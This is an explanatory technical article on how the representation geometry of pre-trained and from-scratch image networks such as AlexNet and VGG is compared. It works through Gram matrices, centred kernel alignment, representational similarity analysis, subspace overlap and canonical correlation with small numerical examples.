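# Do Pre-trained and From-scratch Image Networks Share the Same Large-scale Representation Geometry, and How Is the Similarity Measured?

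## Activation spaces, starting weights and what "the same geometry" means

An image network is a neural network that passes a picture through a series of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers. Each number in the list is the response of one unit in the layer, and the whole list is the layer's representation of the picture. This list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per unit, so a thousand pictures give a thousand points. The distances and angles among these points make up the layer's representation geometry.

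A network's weights are the adjustable numbers that determine how its units respond. Some networks start with random weights and learn everything from one dataset. Others start with weights from an earlier training run, usually on ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs. Whether both kinds of network develop the same large-scale geometry, and whether the answer holds across different network designs, are empirical questions. But they are vague until we specify which networks to compare and what counts as "the same".

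### AlexNet and VGG

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, a reprint of the original paper) describes AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition. The network has eight layers of learned weights. The first five are convolutional, which means that small filters slide across the image or the previous layer's output, and each filter produces a map with one response at each position. The first layer has 96 filters, each 11 pixels square. Max-pooling after the first, second and fifth layers shrinks the maps by keeping only the largest response in each small neighbourhood. The next two layers have 4,096 units each and are fully connected, so every unit receives input from the whole layer before it. The output layer has one unit for each of 1,000 categories. The hidden units are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace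 negative values with zero.

*Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) kept this plan but added more layers. Its networks, named VGG after Oxford's Visual Geometry Group, have 11 to 19 weight layers and use 3-by-3 filters almost throughout. Three such layers in a row cover the same region as one layer of 7-by-7 filters, but they use 27C² weights instead of 49C², where C is the number of maps, and apply the ReLU three times instead of once. Five max-pooling layers shrink the maps. Like AlexNet, the networks end with two layers of 4,096 units and a layer of 1,000 outputs. The earlier layers of the two designs have no natural one-to-one match, since AlexNet has five convolutional layers and the VGG networks have between eight and sixteen.

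### From a set of pictures to a matrix

For n images and a layer with p units, the activation matrix X has a row for each image and a column for each unit. In a convolutional layer, each filter produces a map of activations for each image, and these maps can be arranged in X in more than one way. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde et al., 2025), a survey, suggests flattening all the maps for one image into a single row, which gives AlexNet's first layer 290,400 columns. *Convergent Learning* (Li et al., 2015) treats each filter as one unit and each position in its map as a separate sample, which gives the same layer 96 columns and many more rows.

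Centring subtracts each column's mean, so that the cloud of points is centred on the origin. Without this step, a layer whose units respond strongly to everything would produce large inner products between all pairs of images, and two networks could look alike for that reason alone. The Gram matrix of the centred data is K = XXᵀ, an n-by-n table whose entry Kᵢⱼ is the inner product of the activation vectors for images i and j. It determines every distance in the cloud, because the squared distance between images i and j is Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ.

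As an invented example, suppose the layer has two units and responds to a dog with (5, 1), to a wolf with (4, 2) and to a car with (0, 0). The column means are 3 and 1, so the centred rows are (2, 0), (1, 1) and (−3, −1). The diagonal entries of the Gram matrix are 4, 2 and 10, and the other entries are 2 for dog and wolf, −6 for dog and car, and −4 for wolf and car. The squared distances are 2 for dog and wolf, 26 for dog and car, and 20 for wolf and car.

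The first principal component is the direction in activation space along which the images vary most. Each further component is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the earlier ones. The components are the columns of V in the singular value decomposition X = UΣVᵀ. The squares of the singular values in Σ, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, are proportional to the variance along each component and are also the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix. This list is the variance spectrum. In the example, the spectrum is 15.2 and 0.8, so the first component carries 95% of the variance.

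Each column of U holds the positions of all the images along one component, scaled so that the column has unit length. These columns can be compared across networks because they have one entry per image, provided that both networks received the same images in the same order. The columns of V can't be compared directly because they have one entry per unit, and AlexNet and VGG have different units.

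The participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², is one summary of how many components matter. It equals 1 if a single direction carries all the variance and p if all p directions carry equal shares. For the dog, wolf and car it is 1.1. *The Cross-Architecture Substrate* (2026) reports values of 60 to 300, depending on the kind of image, for features stacked into 5,888 dimensions, or roughly 1 to 5% of the dimensions. Averaging concentrates the variance in far fewer components. *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (2026), which uses AlexNet as a test case, first averaged the responses over all images at the same level of a quantity. One component for number and two for a second quantity then captured more than 90% of the remaining variance in most training states. This low count is weak evidence about the full cloud, because the averaging had already removed most of the variation between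 individual images.

"Large-scale geometry" refers to a layer's dominant structure, the part of its geometry carried by the few components with the largest variance. This structure determines which broad groups of images lie far apart, but not necessarily which images are nearest neighbours. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) compared layers at both scales in ResNet152, a much deeper convolutional network, using 5,000 ImageNet images. Similarity to the output layer rose steadily from the early layers on when measured with linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which follows large-scale correlation. The change was far less gradual in the neighbourhood analysis. Two networks can therefore have similar large-scale geometry but different nearest neighbours.

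### What "pre-trained versus random" can mean

The word "random" has caused some confusion in this literature because it is used for both untrained and trained networks. *Correspondence of Deep Neural Networks and the Brain for Visual Textures* (2018) compared a pre-trained AlexNet with an untrained one that had random weights between −1 and 1. Other studies use "random initialisation" for networks that started from random weights and were then fully trained. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, distinguished the cases with a scheme of four states, in which the source dataset is the one used for pre-training and the target dataset is the one of interest.

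| State | Starting weights | Training on the target dataset | Label in Neyshabur and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | learned on the source dataset | none | P |
| Untrained | random | none | RI |
| Fine-tuned | learned on the source dataset | yes | P-T |
| From-scratch | random | yes | RI-T |

Two of these networks can be similar because training led them from separate starting weights to the same result (convergence), or because one started from the other's weights or both started from those of a third network (inheritance). Inheritance has a strong effect. Neyshabur and colleagues blended the weights of two finished networks in varying proportions. When the two were fine-tuned copies of one pre-trained network, every blend performed well. When both were trained from scratch, performance dropped sharply for the blends in the middle, even if the networks had started from identical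 random weights. On a dataset of clip art, the distance between the weights of two fine-tuned networks was 178, compared with 822 for two from-scratch networks. The gap was much narrower for chest X-rays (200 compared with 255).

A high similarity score between two fine-tuned copies of the same network, or between a pre-trained network and its own fine-tuned version, is weak evidence that image networks in general develop the same geometry. These pairs show how much of the original geometry survived fine-tuning. Evidence of convergence has to come from networks that don't share starting weights. The mildest test compares two from-scratch networks that differ only in their seed. Comparing a fine-tuned network with a from-scratch one isolates the effect of the starting weights, because both are trained on the target dataset. Comparing a pre-trained network with a from-scratch one is more demanding,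 because the training images usually differ too. Untrained networks serve as a control, since any geometry they share with a trained network comes from the architecture and the input images.

A network's label does not always show where its starting weights came from. Simonyan and Zisserman could not at first rely on random weights for their deeper networks, so they trained an 11-layer version and used its first four convolutional layers and three fully connected layers to initialize the deeper ones. Two deeper VGG networks that began this way share some of their starting weights, although both learned only from ImageNet. Simonyan and Zisserman later found that a better way of drawing the random weights made this copying unnecessary.

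### Four networks, six pairs

AlexNet and VGG each have a pre-trained and a from-scratch version, which makes four networks and six pairs.

| Pair | What differs |
|---|---|
| Pre-trained AlexNet, from-scratch AlexNet | training |
| Pre-trained VGG, from-scratch VGG | training |
| Pre-trained AlexNet, pre-trained VGG | architecture |
| From-scratch AlexNet, from-scratch VGG | architecture |
| Pre-trained AlexNet, from-scratch VGG | both |
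| From-scratch AlexNet, pre-trained VGG | both |

All six test convergence, provided that each network began from its own random weights. The design lets an experimenter compare the effects of architecture and training. If changing the architecture lowers the score a lot and changing the training hardly lowers it, the pairs that differ in both should score about as low as the pairs that differ only in architecture.

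"Training" here combines the starting weights with the dataset, because the pre-trained networks were never trained on the target images. Using fine-tuned networks instead would separate the two. Each cell also has only one network, so we can't tell how much two networks would differ because of the seed alone. Training a second AlexNet and a second VGG from scratch would let us measure this.

### Why units do not line up

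Comparing unit 17 in one network with unit 17 in another tells us nothing useful, because the numbering of units within a layer has no meaning. If you swap two units in a layer, and swap their incoming and outgoing weights to match, the network still computes exactly the same function. Krizhevsky and colleagues remark in passing that the order of AlexNet's filters is arbitrary.

In 2015, Li and colleagues trained four AlexNet-type networks on ImageNet from different random weights and matched each unit in one network with its most correlated unit in another. The networks' accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of one another. In the first convolutional layer, 17% of units had no partner with a correlation above 0.5. This share rose to 37%, 63% and 92% over the next three layers and was 75% in the fifth. One explanation they offer is that one network may use six filters to cover the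 variation among faces where another uses five, so the sixth has no counterpart even though both sets span the same subspace. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) builds on this idea and describes a group of units by the subspace their response vectors span, because the next layer forms weighted sums of those vectors.

So a comparison has to ignore some differences. Klabunde and colleagues define a measure as invariant to a class of transformations if applying any transformation in the class to either matrix leaves the score unchanged. Four classes matter most.

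| Change that the measure ignores | Effect on X | What the change preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering of units | XP, with P a permutation matrix | each unit's responses, all distances and angles |
| Rotation or reflection | XQ, with QQᵀ = I | all distances and angles |
| Uniform scaling | aX, with a > 0 | angles and the ratios of distances |
| Any invertible linear map | XA, with A invertible | only the subspace that the columns span |

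Reordering is a special case of rotation or reflection, and the first three rows are all special cases of the fourth. Rotation leaves the Gram matrix unchanged, because (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. We can therefore say that two layers have "the same geometry" if their centred Gram matrices are equal up to a positive scale factor. This definition also works for layers of different widths.

There is a decent argument for a similarity measure that ignores every invertible linear map. The next layer multiplies X by its weights W, so replacing X with XA and W with A⁻¹W changes nothing downstream. But Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) argue in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that such a measure breaks down once a layer has at least as many units as there are images. If the activations have full rank, some invertible A then turns any such matrix into any other, so the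 measure gives every comparison the same score. With 4,000 images and a 4,096-unit layer, it could not distinguish a trained VGG from an untrained one. They also argue that the scale of a direction carries information, since gradient descent learns fastest along directions of high variance and networks from different seeds develop similar large principal components.

An invertible linear map can change whether the dog or the wolf is closer to the car. For example, doubling the second unit's responses raises the squared distance from car to dog from 26 to 29 and from car to wolf from 20 to 32, so the dog replaces the wolf as the car's closer neighbour.

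Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights changes the geometry but not the network's output. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) proves that reordering units and rescaling them by positive factors, alone or combined, are the only invertible linear maps before a ReLU that a linear map after it can undo. In a purely linear network the next layer can undo any rotation, as *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) points out. A ReLU prevents this because it cuts off negative values along the axes of the individual units, and rotating beforehand changes what it cuts. Godfrey and colleagues tested this on a small convolutional network by transforming one layer before its ReLU, freezing the network up to that point and retraining the rest. Accuracy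 recovered much better after a random reordering and rescaling than after a random rotation.

A measure built on the Gram matrix thus ignores rotations that a ReLU network cannot simply absorb into its weights, and it changes under rescalings that leave the output unchanged. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, describe an extreme case where small networks that compute exactly the same function have nearly uncorrelated uncentred Gram matrices. Ignoring rotation also discards some real agreement between networks. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) found that the axes of individual units line up across network designs and training data more closely than expected by chance.

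This loss of information is acceptable when the question is about the broad arrangement of images, but it would not be for a question about single units. CKA, which measures how well two centred Gram matrices match, is unchanged by reordering, rotation and uniform scaling but changes under other linear maps. Subspace overlap, which is based on the principal angles between two sets of leading components, also does not depend on how the variance is divided among those components.

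## How centred kernel alignment works

CKA takes two layers' responses to the same images and returns a number between 0 and 1. The benchmark *ReSi* (2024) describes it as one of the most commonly used similarity measures. The calculation is short enough to do by hand for three images, such as the dog, wolf and car from the earlier example. Their centred responses in the first network were (2, 0), (1, 1) and (−3, −1).

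Suppose a second network responds to the dog with (3, 2), to the wolf with (3, 0) and to the car with (0, 1). The column means are 2 and 1, so the centred rows of its activation matrix Y are (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−2, 0). Both networks place the car far from the animals, but the second separates the dog from the wolf more sharply.

### From two Gram matrices to one score

As before, the first network's Gram matrix K has diagonal entries of 4 for dog, 2 for wolf and 10 for car. Its off-diagonal entries are 2 for dog and wolf, −6 for dog and car, and −4 for wolf and car. The second network's Gram matrix, L = YYᵀ, has diagonal entries of 2 for dog, 2 for wolf and 4 for car. Its off-diagonal entries are 0 for dog and wolf, and −2 for each animal with the car.

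The next step is to multiply the two tables entry by entry and add up the products. The diagonal gives 4×2 + 2×2 + 10×4 = 52. The three entries above the diagonal give 2×0 + 6×2 + 4×2 = 20, and the same values appear below it, so together they add 40. The total, 92, is the inner product ⟨K, L⟩. Dividing it by (n − 1)², which is 4 here, gives the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a statistic originally used to test whether two sets of variables are independent.

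HSIC depends on the units of measurement. If every response in one network doubles, HSIC grows by a factor of four although the shape of the cloud is the same. CKA removes this dependence by dividing by the size of each table:

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The factor (n − 1)² cancels. In the example the norms are √232 and √40, so CKA = 92 / 96.3 = 0.955.

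*Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) explains that the formula is the cosine of the angle between the two Gram matrices when each is written out as one long list of numbers. The angle in the example is about 17 degrees.

Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* that CKA doesn't behave like a distance, because it violates the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. Suppose a from-scratch AlexNet scores 0.9 with a pre-trained AlexNet, which in turn scores 0.9 with a pre-trained VGG. A score of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees, and the two angles can add up, so the from-scratch AlexNet and the VGG might score as little as 0.62. Finding their actual score requires comparing those two networks directly.

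### The same score from the units

The formula above compares images with images. An equivalent one compares units with units. The inner product of the Gram matrices is the trace (the sum of the diagonal) of their product, and moving the last factor in a trace to the front leaves it unchanged:

⟨K, L⟩ = tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = tr(YᵀXXᵀY) = ‖YᵀX‖²

The matrix YᵀX has one entry for each pair of units, one from each network. Each entry, divided by n − 1, is the covariance of the two units across the images. The same manipulation turns ‖K‖ into ‖XᵀX‖, so

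CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

For the three images, the entries of YᵀX are 9, 3, 1 and −1, and their squares again add up to 92. Because the numerator is a sum of squares, linear CKA can't be negative. It is zero only if every unit in one layer is uncorrelated with every unit in the other.

Which form takes less computation depends on whether the layer has more units than there are images. With 1,000 images and all 290,400 columns of AlexNet's first layer, a Gram matrix has a million entries, whereas XᵀX would have about 84 billion. With 50,000 images and a 64-unit layer, XᵀX is far smaller.

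### Why the widest directions dominate

Let λ₁, λ₂, … and u₁, u₂, … be the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of K, and μ₁, μ₂, … and v₁, v₂, … those of L. Writing K as the sum of the terms λᵢuᵢuᵢᵀ, and L likewise, gives the spectral form in Kornblith and colleagues:

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ·vⱼ)² / (√Σλᵢ² √Σμⱼ²)

The squared dot product is 1 if two components arrange the images in the same way, apart from a possible flip, and 0 if the arrangements are unrelated. CKA weights each squared dot product by the variances of both components. In the example, the variances λ are 15.2 and 0.8, and the variances μ are 6 and 2.

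| Component in first network | Component in second network | Weight λμ | Match (u·v)² | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 91.3 | 0.985 | 89.9 |
| 1 | 2 | 30.4 | 0.015 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 4.7 | 0.015 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.985 | 1.6 |

The second components match each other exactly as well as the first components do, but they contribute less than 2% of the total.

This weighting can hide a lot of disagreement. Suppose two layers each have one component with variance 10 and ten components with variance 1, so the large component carries only half the variance. CKA is 100/110, or 0.91, if only the large components match perfectly and the rest don't match at all, but 10/110, or 0.09, if only the ten small ones do. A high score therefore shows that the dominant structures agree, but not whether the rest does.

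### What stretching does to the score

Stretching a single direction changes the score, though sometimes only a little. If we double the responses of the first network's second unit, CKA between the original and stretched layers is still 0.973, because the stretch mostly affects a direction with little variance. If we multiply the responses by ten, the score falls to 0.70.

Copying a unit has a similar effect. The Gram matrix is a sum with one term for each unit, so adding a copy doubles that unit's term, just as multiplying its responses by √2 would. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) therefore treats scaling and duplication together. It also proves that two networks can match under its weaker definition of alignment without matching in raw linear CKA.

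Kornblith and colleagues wanted a measure that does not change under rotation but does change under stretching. They show that a measure that stays the same under both rotation and the separate rescaling of units must also stay the same under every invertible linear map, because any such map consists of a rotation, then a rescaling of the axes, then another rotation.

Their argument for ignoring rotation is based on how networks are trained. If the starting weights come from a distribution with no preferred direction, such as independent Gaussian draws, then a fixed rotation of a layer's activations leaves the distribution of possible training runs unchanged, while an arbitrary linear map does not. They argue against ignoring stretching because distances between images, which depend mostly on the large components, are useful in practice. For example, style transfer, which redraws one picture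 in the manner of another, relies on these distances.

Removing the variance weights leaves the sum of (uᵢ·vⱼ)². Divided by the number of components in the narrower layer, this sum is the mean squared correlation from canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older method that looks for the best-correlated combinations of units in two layers. This measure is exactly 1 for the dog, wolf and car, as it would be for any two layers with two independent units each, because three centred images span only two dimensions.

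Kornblith and colleagues describe a family of measures between the two extremes that replaces each weight λ with λ/(λ + κ) and normalises the result. At κ = 0 all components count equally, and as κ grows the score approaches linear CKA. They chose linear CKA partly because it has no parameter to tune, and they accept that other weightings may suit other purposes.

Some evidence counts against treating variance as a measure of importance. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) joined the lower part of one trained network to the upper part of another through a linear layer of restricted rank. They concluded that the size of a principal component does not correspond directly to how much information it carries. This is not an objection to using CKA to compare large-scale geometry, because variance defines the dominant structure,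 but it matters a good deal when researchers use CKA to decide whether two networks rely on the same information.

### The RBF kernel and the older names

CKA can measure the similarity between two images with functions other than the inner product. The usual alternative is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which gives images at distance d a similarity of exp(−d²/2σ²). The bandwidth σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance between images, so that uniform scaling doesn't change the score.

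*An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) shows that using this kernel amounts to replacing each squared distance with a value that levels off as the distance grows. With σ at 0.4 of the median distance, the first network's squared distances of 2 (dog and wolf), 20 (wolf and car) and 26 (dog and car) become 0.54, 1.91 and 1.97. The car is still far from both animals, but it is now almost equally far from each.

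A small bandwidth therefore shifts the emphasis to local structure, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes. A very large bandwidth gives nearly the same result as linear CKA, because the exponential is nearly a straight line over the distances that occur. Kornblith and colleagues found similar results with the two kernels in most experiments, but when they tested matching layers across networks, the linear kernel was right 99.3% of the time and the kernel with a bandwidth of 0.2 was right 80.6% of the time. The linear kernel is the natural choice for large-scale geometry, and it doesn't require setting a bandwidth.

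Linear CKA is much older than its use on neural networks. Statisticians know it as the RV coefficient, which Robert and Escoufier described in 1976, so a paper that reports an RV coefficient between two layers is reporting linear CKA. Kornblith and colleagues also identify it with Tucker's congruence coefficient from 1951.

### Representational similarity analysis

Neuroscientists had a closely related method, representational similarity analysis (RSA), before CKA reached machine learning. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, connect RSA to work by the psychologists Shepard and Chipman, who in 1970 compared two sets of relations among the same objects instead of comparing the objects' representations directly. Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced RSA in 2008, applying this idea to brain recordings. The experimenter tabulates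 how dissimilar each pair of stimuli is in each system, then correlates the two tables. Klabunde and colleagues note that RSA originally used Pearson correlation to compare the stimuli and Spearman's rank correlation to compare the tables, but many other combinations are in use.

One of those combinations is equivalent to linear CKA. It uses squared Euclidean distances, Dᵢⱼ = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ, and centres the table so that every row and column sums to zero. Centring removes Kᵢᵢ, which is constant along a row, and Kⱼⱼ, which is constant down a column, leaving only the centred form of −2K. The factor of −2 appears in both networks' tables, so it cancels in the cosine and the result is linear CKA. Williams proves the general version, which also covers nonlinear kernels.

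Without the centring step, the cosine between the raw distance tables in the running example is 0.969, compared with a CKA of 0.955. The gap can be much wider, for example if one network places the dog and wolf together at 1 and the car at −2, while another places the dog at 1, the wolf at −1 and the car between them at 0. Each network ignores the distinction the other makes, so CKA is 0. The uncentred cosine is still 1/3, because distances are never negative and any two distance tables therefore overlap to some degree. Williams reports that no arrangement of three points in a plane can bring the uncentred score below 1/3. He leans towards centring but says that its merits need more study.

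On real data, CKA and RSA often agree. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) measured the alignment of brain regions during scene viewing with both CKA and an RSA based on Pearson correlation, and the results correlated at 0.91 across regions. CKA gave higher alignment than RSA in part of the higher visual cortex and lower alignment in early visual areas, which the study attributes to CKA's sensitivity to a few dominant components. RSA and CKA scores should therefore not be listed in one table as though they were the same quantity.

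### Choices that change the number

Two experimenters can get different linear CKA scores for the same pair of networks. For convolutional layers, the most common reason is that the experimenters convert the feature maps into an activation matrix in different ways.

With flattened maps, each entry of the Gram matrix compares position s in one picture with the same position s in the other:

Kᵢⱼ = Σₛ xᵢ(s)·xⱼ(s)

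Here xᵢ(s) is the centred list of filter responses to image i at position s. If a filter for dogs' ears responds on the left of one photograph and on the right of another, the two responses don't count as a match in this sum. But the score does not depend on which positions are next to each other. Williams and colleagues point out that measures of this kind give the same result if the positions are scrambled in the same way for every image, since this only reorders the columns.

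Average pooling replaces each map with its mean, so that a layer with 96 filters has 96 columns. With m positions, the Gram matrix becomes

Kᵢⱼ = (1/m²) Σₛ Σₜ xᵢ(s)·xⱼ(t)

Pooling compares every position in one picture with every position in the other, so an ear in one can match an ear in the other even if they are in different places. Pooled CKA therefore measures whether the networks agree on what is in the pictures, while flattened CKA also depends on where it is. Pooling discards the layout, which may be a large part of what an early layer represents.

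Treating each position as a separate sample keeps the spatial layout without giving each position its own columns. Klabunde and colleagues warn that both networks' maps must then have the same height and width, or the experimenter has to resample one of them. AlexNet's first-layer maps are 55 by 55 and VGG's are 224 by 224, so their measured similarity would depend partly on the resampling. Flattening and pooling avoid this problem because they keep one row per image, but flattened layers may need many images. For a related rotation-invariant distance, Williams and colleagues found that the flattened value was still rising at 10,000 test images, while a version designed for convolutional layers approached its final value with fewer images.

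A CKA score depends on the set of images as well as the two layers being compared. In the running example, entries in the car's row and column contribute 80 of the numerator's total of 92. If the test set contained only dogs and wolves, the split between animals and vehicles would disappear from both clouds, and the score would depend on finer distinctions.

Choosing which layers to compare is harder when the architectures differ. An eight-layer AlexNet and a sixteen-layer VGG have 128 possible layer pairs, and reporting the best match for each layer will give higher numbers than fixing the pairs in advance. The result also depends on whether the responses are taken before or after the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and so moves the points. In a translation network, Kornblith and colleagues found that linear CKA identified the corresponding sublayer between 74% and 96% of the time,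 depending on where in the sublayer they took the activations.

Large image sets can take up too much memory, so many experimenters process the images in small batches. A program can still compute linear CKA exactly this way, because XᵀX, YᵀX and YᵀY are sums over images. It adds them up batch by batch and keeps running column totals for the centring. The layers must be narrow enough for these unit-by-unit matrices to fit in memory.

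For wider layers, the usual shortcut is to compute a Gram matrix for each batch and average the results. This doesn't give the full score, because images in different batches are never compared and each batch is centred on its own mean. Averaging the finished CKA scores is particularly risky. After centring, the representations of two images are always equal and opposite, so a batch of two gives a CKA of exactly 1 for any pair of networks that tell the images apart, and averaging over more such batches still gives 1. Averaging the HSIC terms before taking the ratio doesn't fix this by itself, which is one reason to use the debiased HSIC estimators that Klabunde and colleagues mention for cases with fewer images than units.

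## How subspace overlap works, and when it disagrees with CKA

CKA weights every match between two components by their variances. Subspace overlap uses variance only to choose which components to compare. The experimenter keeps the k components with the most variance from each network and measures how close the two sets come to spanning the same space. How the variance is divided among those k components does not affect the score.

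### Principal angles

Each component gives each of the n images a position along a line, so we can write it as a vector of n positions. Let the columns of U be the first network's top k components, u₁ to uₖ, and the columns of V be the second network's, v₁ to vₖ. Both matrices have one row per image, unlike the V in the singular value decomposition, which stood for directions among the units. Each set of columns spans a k-dimensional subspace of image space.

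The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The second is the smallest such angle among vectors at right angles to the first pair, and so on until there are k angles. The subspaces are identical if every angle is 0 and orthogonal if every angle is 90 degrees.

Finding the angles doesn't require a search. A unit vector in the first subspace has the form Ua and one in the second has the form Vb, where a and b are lists of k weights with unit length. The cosine of the angle between them is aᵀ(UᵀV)b. The largest value this can take is the largest singular value of the k-by-k matrix UᵀV, and the other singular values are the cosines of the other angles, a result for which Kornblith and colleagues cite a 1973 paper by Björck and Golub. Overlap is the mean of the squared cosines:

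Overlap = (σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / k = ‖UᵀV‖² / k

The squared norm is the sum of every (uᵢ·vⱼ)², so subspace overlap is the numerator of CKA without the variance weights, limited to the first k components and divided by k.

In an invented example with k = 2, two networks process four images: a dog, a wolf, a car and a truck. The first network's leading component separates the animals from the vehicles, and its next component separates the dog from the wolf. The second network's leading component separates the truck from the other three images, and its next component separates the car from the other three.

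| Component | Dog | Wolf | Car | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| u₂ | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| v₁ | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.15 | −0.85 |
| v₂ | 0.35 | 0.35 | −0.85 | 0.15 |

The top row of UᵀV is (0.71, 0.71) and the bottom row is (0, 0), so every component in one network is at least 45 degrees from every component in the other. But the singular values are 1 and 0, so the two subspaces share one direction exactly and the other principal angle is 90 degrees. The shared direction is u₁, the split between animals and vehicles, which can be recovered in the other network by adding v₁ and v₂ and rescaling. The overlap is 0.5. Comparing components one at a time would have missed the shared direction.

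### The chance level and the choice of k

With four images, the lowest possible overlap between two planes is 0.5, so that score does not indicate moderate agreement. Centring leaves n − 1 = 3 dimensions, and two planes through the origin of a three-dimensional space always share a line.

Two unrelated k-dimensional subspaces have an average overlap of k/(n − 1). The squared cosines between a random unit vector in the centred space and n − 1 perpendicular axes add up to 1, so each is 1/(n − 1) on average. If k of those axes are the columns of U, their squared cosines add up to k/(n − 1) on average. This holds for every column of V, so it also holds for the overlap, which is the mean over those columns. Randomly shuffling the order of one network's images gives the same average.

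For the four images, the chance level is 2/3. With k = 10 and 1,000 images, it is 10/999, or about 0.01, so an overlap of 0.1 would be ten times the chance level. With the same k and only 100 images, unrelated networks would score about 0.1. Raising k also raises the chance level, which is about half the maximum score at k = 500 and n = 1,000.

The choice of k can also change the overlap in less predictable ways. Suppose two networks have the same three leading directions, but with the second and third swapped. Overlap is 1 at k = 1, falls to 0.5 at k = 2 and returns to 1 at k = 3. If the variances of those two directions are nearly equal, a slightly different set of images might reverse their order, so the dip at k = 2 would be almost no evidence of a difference between the networks. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Common Principal Subspace of Deep Features in Neural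 Networks*, used only the top component and reported that the second and later ones gave no consistent results.

It's safer to cut off the subspace where the variance spectrum has a clear gap, and to report overlap for a range of k alongside the chance level instead of a single number.

### Image space and unit space

The calculation so far needs only that both networks receive the same images in the same order, so it works for AlexNet and VGG. Another kind, unit-space overlap, compares the leading directions among the units. Its vectors have one entry per unit, so it makes sense only if unit 17 in one network corresponds to unit 17 in the other, and likewise for every other unit. AlexNet and VGG both have layers with 4,096 units, so a program will return a unit-space overlap for them, but the number is meaningless because their units don't correspond.

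A network and its fine-tuned copy share coordinates because each unit in the copy started with the weights of its counterpart. Unit-space overlap can therefore measure whether the same combinations of units still carry most of the variance. Unlike image-space overlap, it also allows a different set of images for each network, such as ImageNet photographs for the original and chest X-rays for the copy.

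One overlap can fall without the other. Swapping two units in the copy, along with their weights, can lower unit-space overlap without moving any image relative to the others. The copy could also keep the same leading combinations of units but place different images at the two ends of each, which would lower only the image-space overlap.

When two networks share coordinates, researchers can compare their weights directly, without any images. *CERSA* (2026), which proposes a memory-saving method of fine-tuning, does this for ViT-Large, an image network built on attention instead of convolution. It compares three of the attention matrices from each of three layers before and after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and concludes that fine-tuning doesn't significantly alter their leading subspaces.

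That result is about inheritance in the weights, so it doesn't settle what happened to the arrangement of the images. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) trained VGG and two other convolutional designs on five of the CIFAR-10 classes and then on the remaining five. They used CKA to compare each layer's activations before and after the second round. The early layers stayed much the same, but the later ones changed significantly. The networks and the training differ from those in *CERSA*, so the findings don't conflict. But small weight changes in successive layers can add up, so even when the weight subspace is stable, the activations still need to be compared.

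### Canonical correlation and its variants

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) also gives principal angles. It finds the weighted sum of one layer's units and the weighted sum of the other's that correlate most strongly across the images, then the most strongly correlated pair that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. For centred data, the correlation between two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, and the weighted sums of a layer's units make up its column space. The canonical correlations, written ρ, are therefore the cosines of the principal angles between the two full column spaces. Their mean square is subspace overlap without truncation, at least for layers with the same number of independent units.

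Some papers average ρ and others average ρ². If every correlation is 0.5, the same pair of layers scores 0.5 or 0.25.

Without truncation, a direction with almost no variance counts as much as the one with the most. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, looked for evidence that many of these directions are noise. They compared a layer during training with its own final state and found that many correlations were still changing well after the network's performance had levelled off. They then compared an early point in training with the halfway point and picked out the 100 directions that had changed least and the 100 that had changed most. The first group remained stable for the rest of training, while the second quickly became uncorrelated with its earlier state. They argue that a plain average over all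 directions will usually understate how much two layers share, because it includes so many unstable ones.

Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) deals with this by truncating first. In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) keep enough components of each layer to explain 99% of its variance, run CCA on those components and average the correlations. SVCCA is therefore close to subspace overlap with a k that differs from layer to layer. However, their appendix applies the 99% rule to the singular values, which keeps more components than applying it to their squares, the variances. The rule also keeps far more directions than the network may need. In one 512-unit layer of a CIFAR-10 network, the top 25 SVCCA directions alone gave nearly the same accuracy as the full layer.

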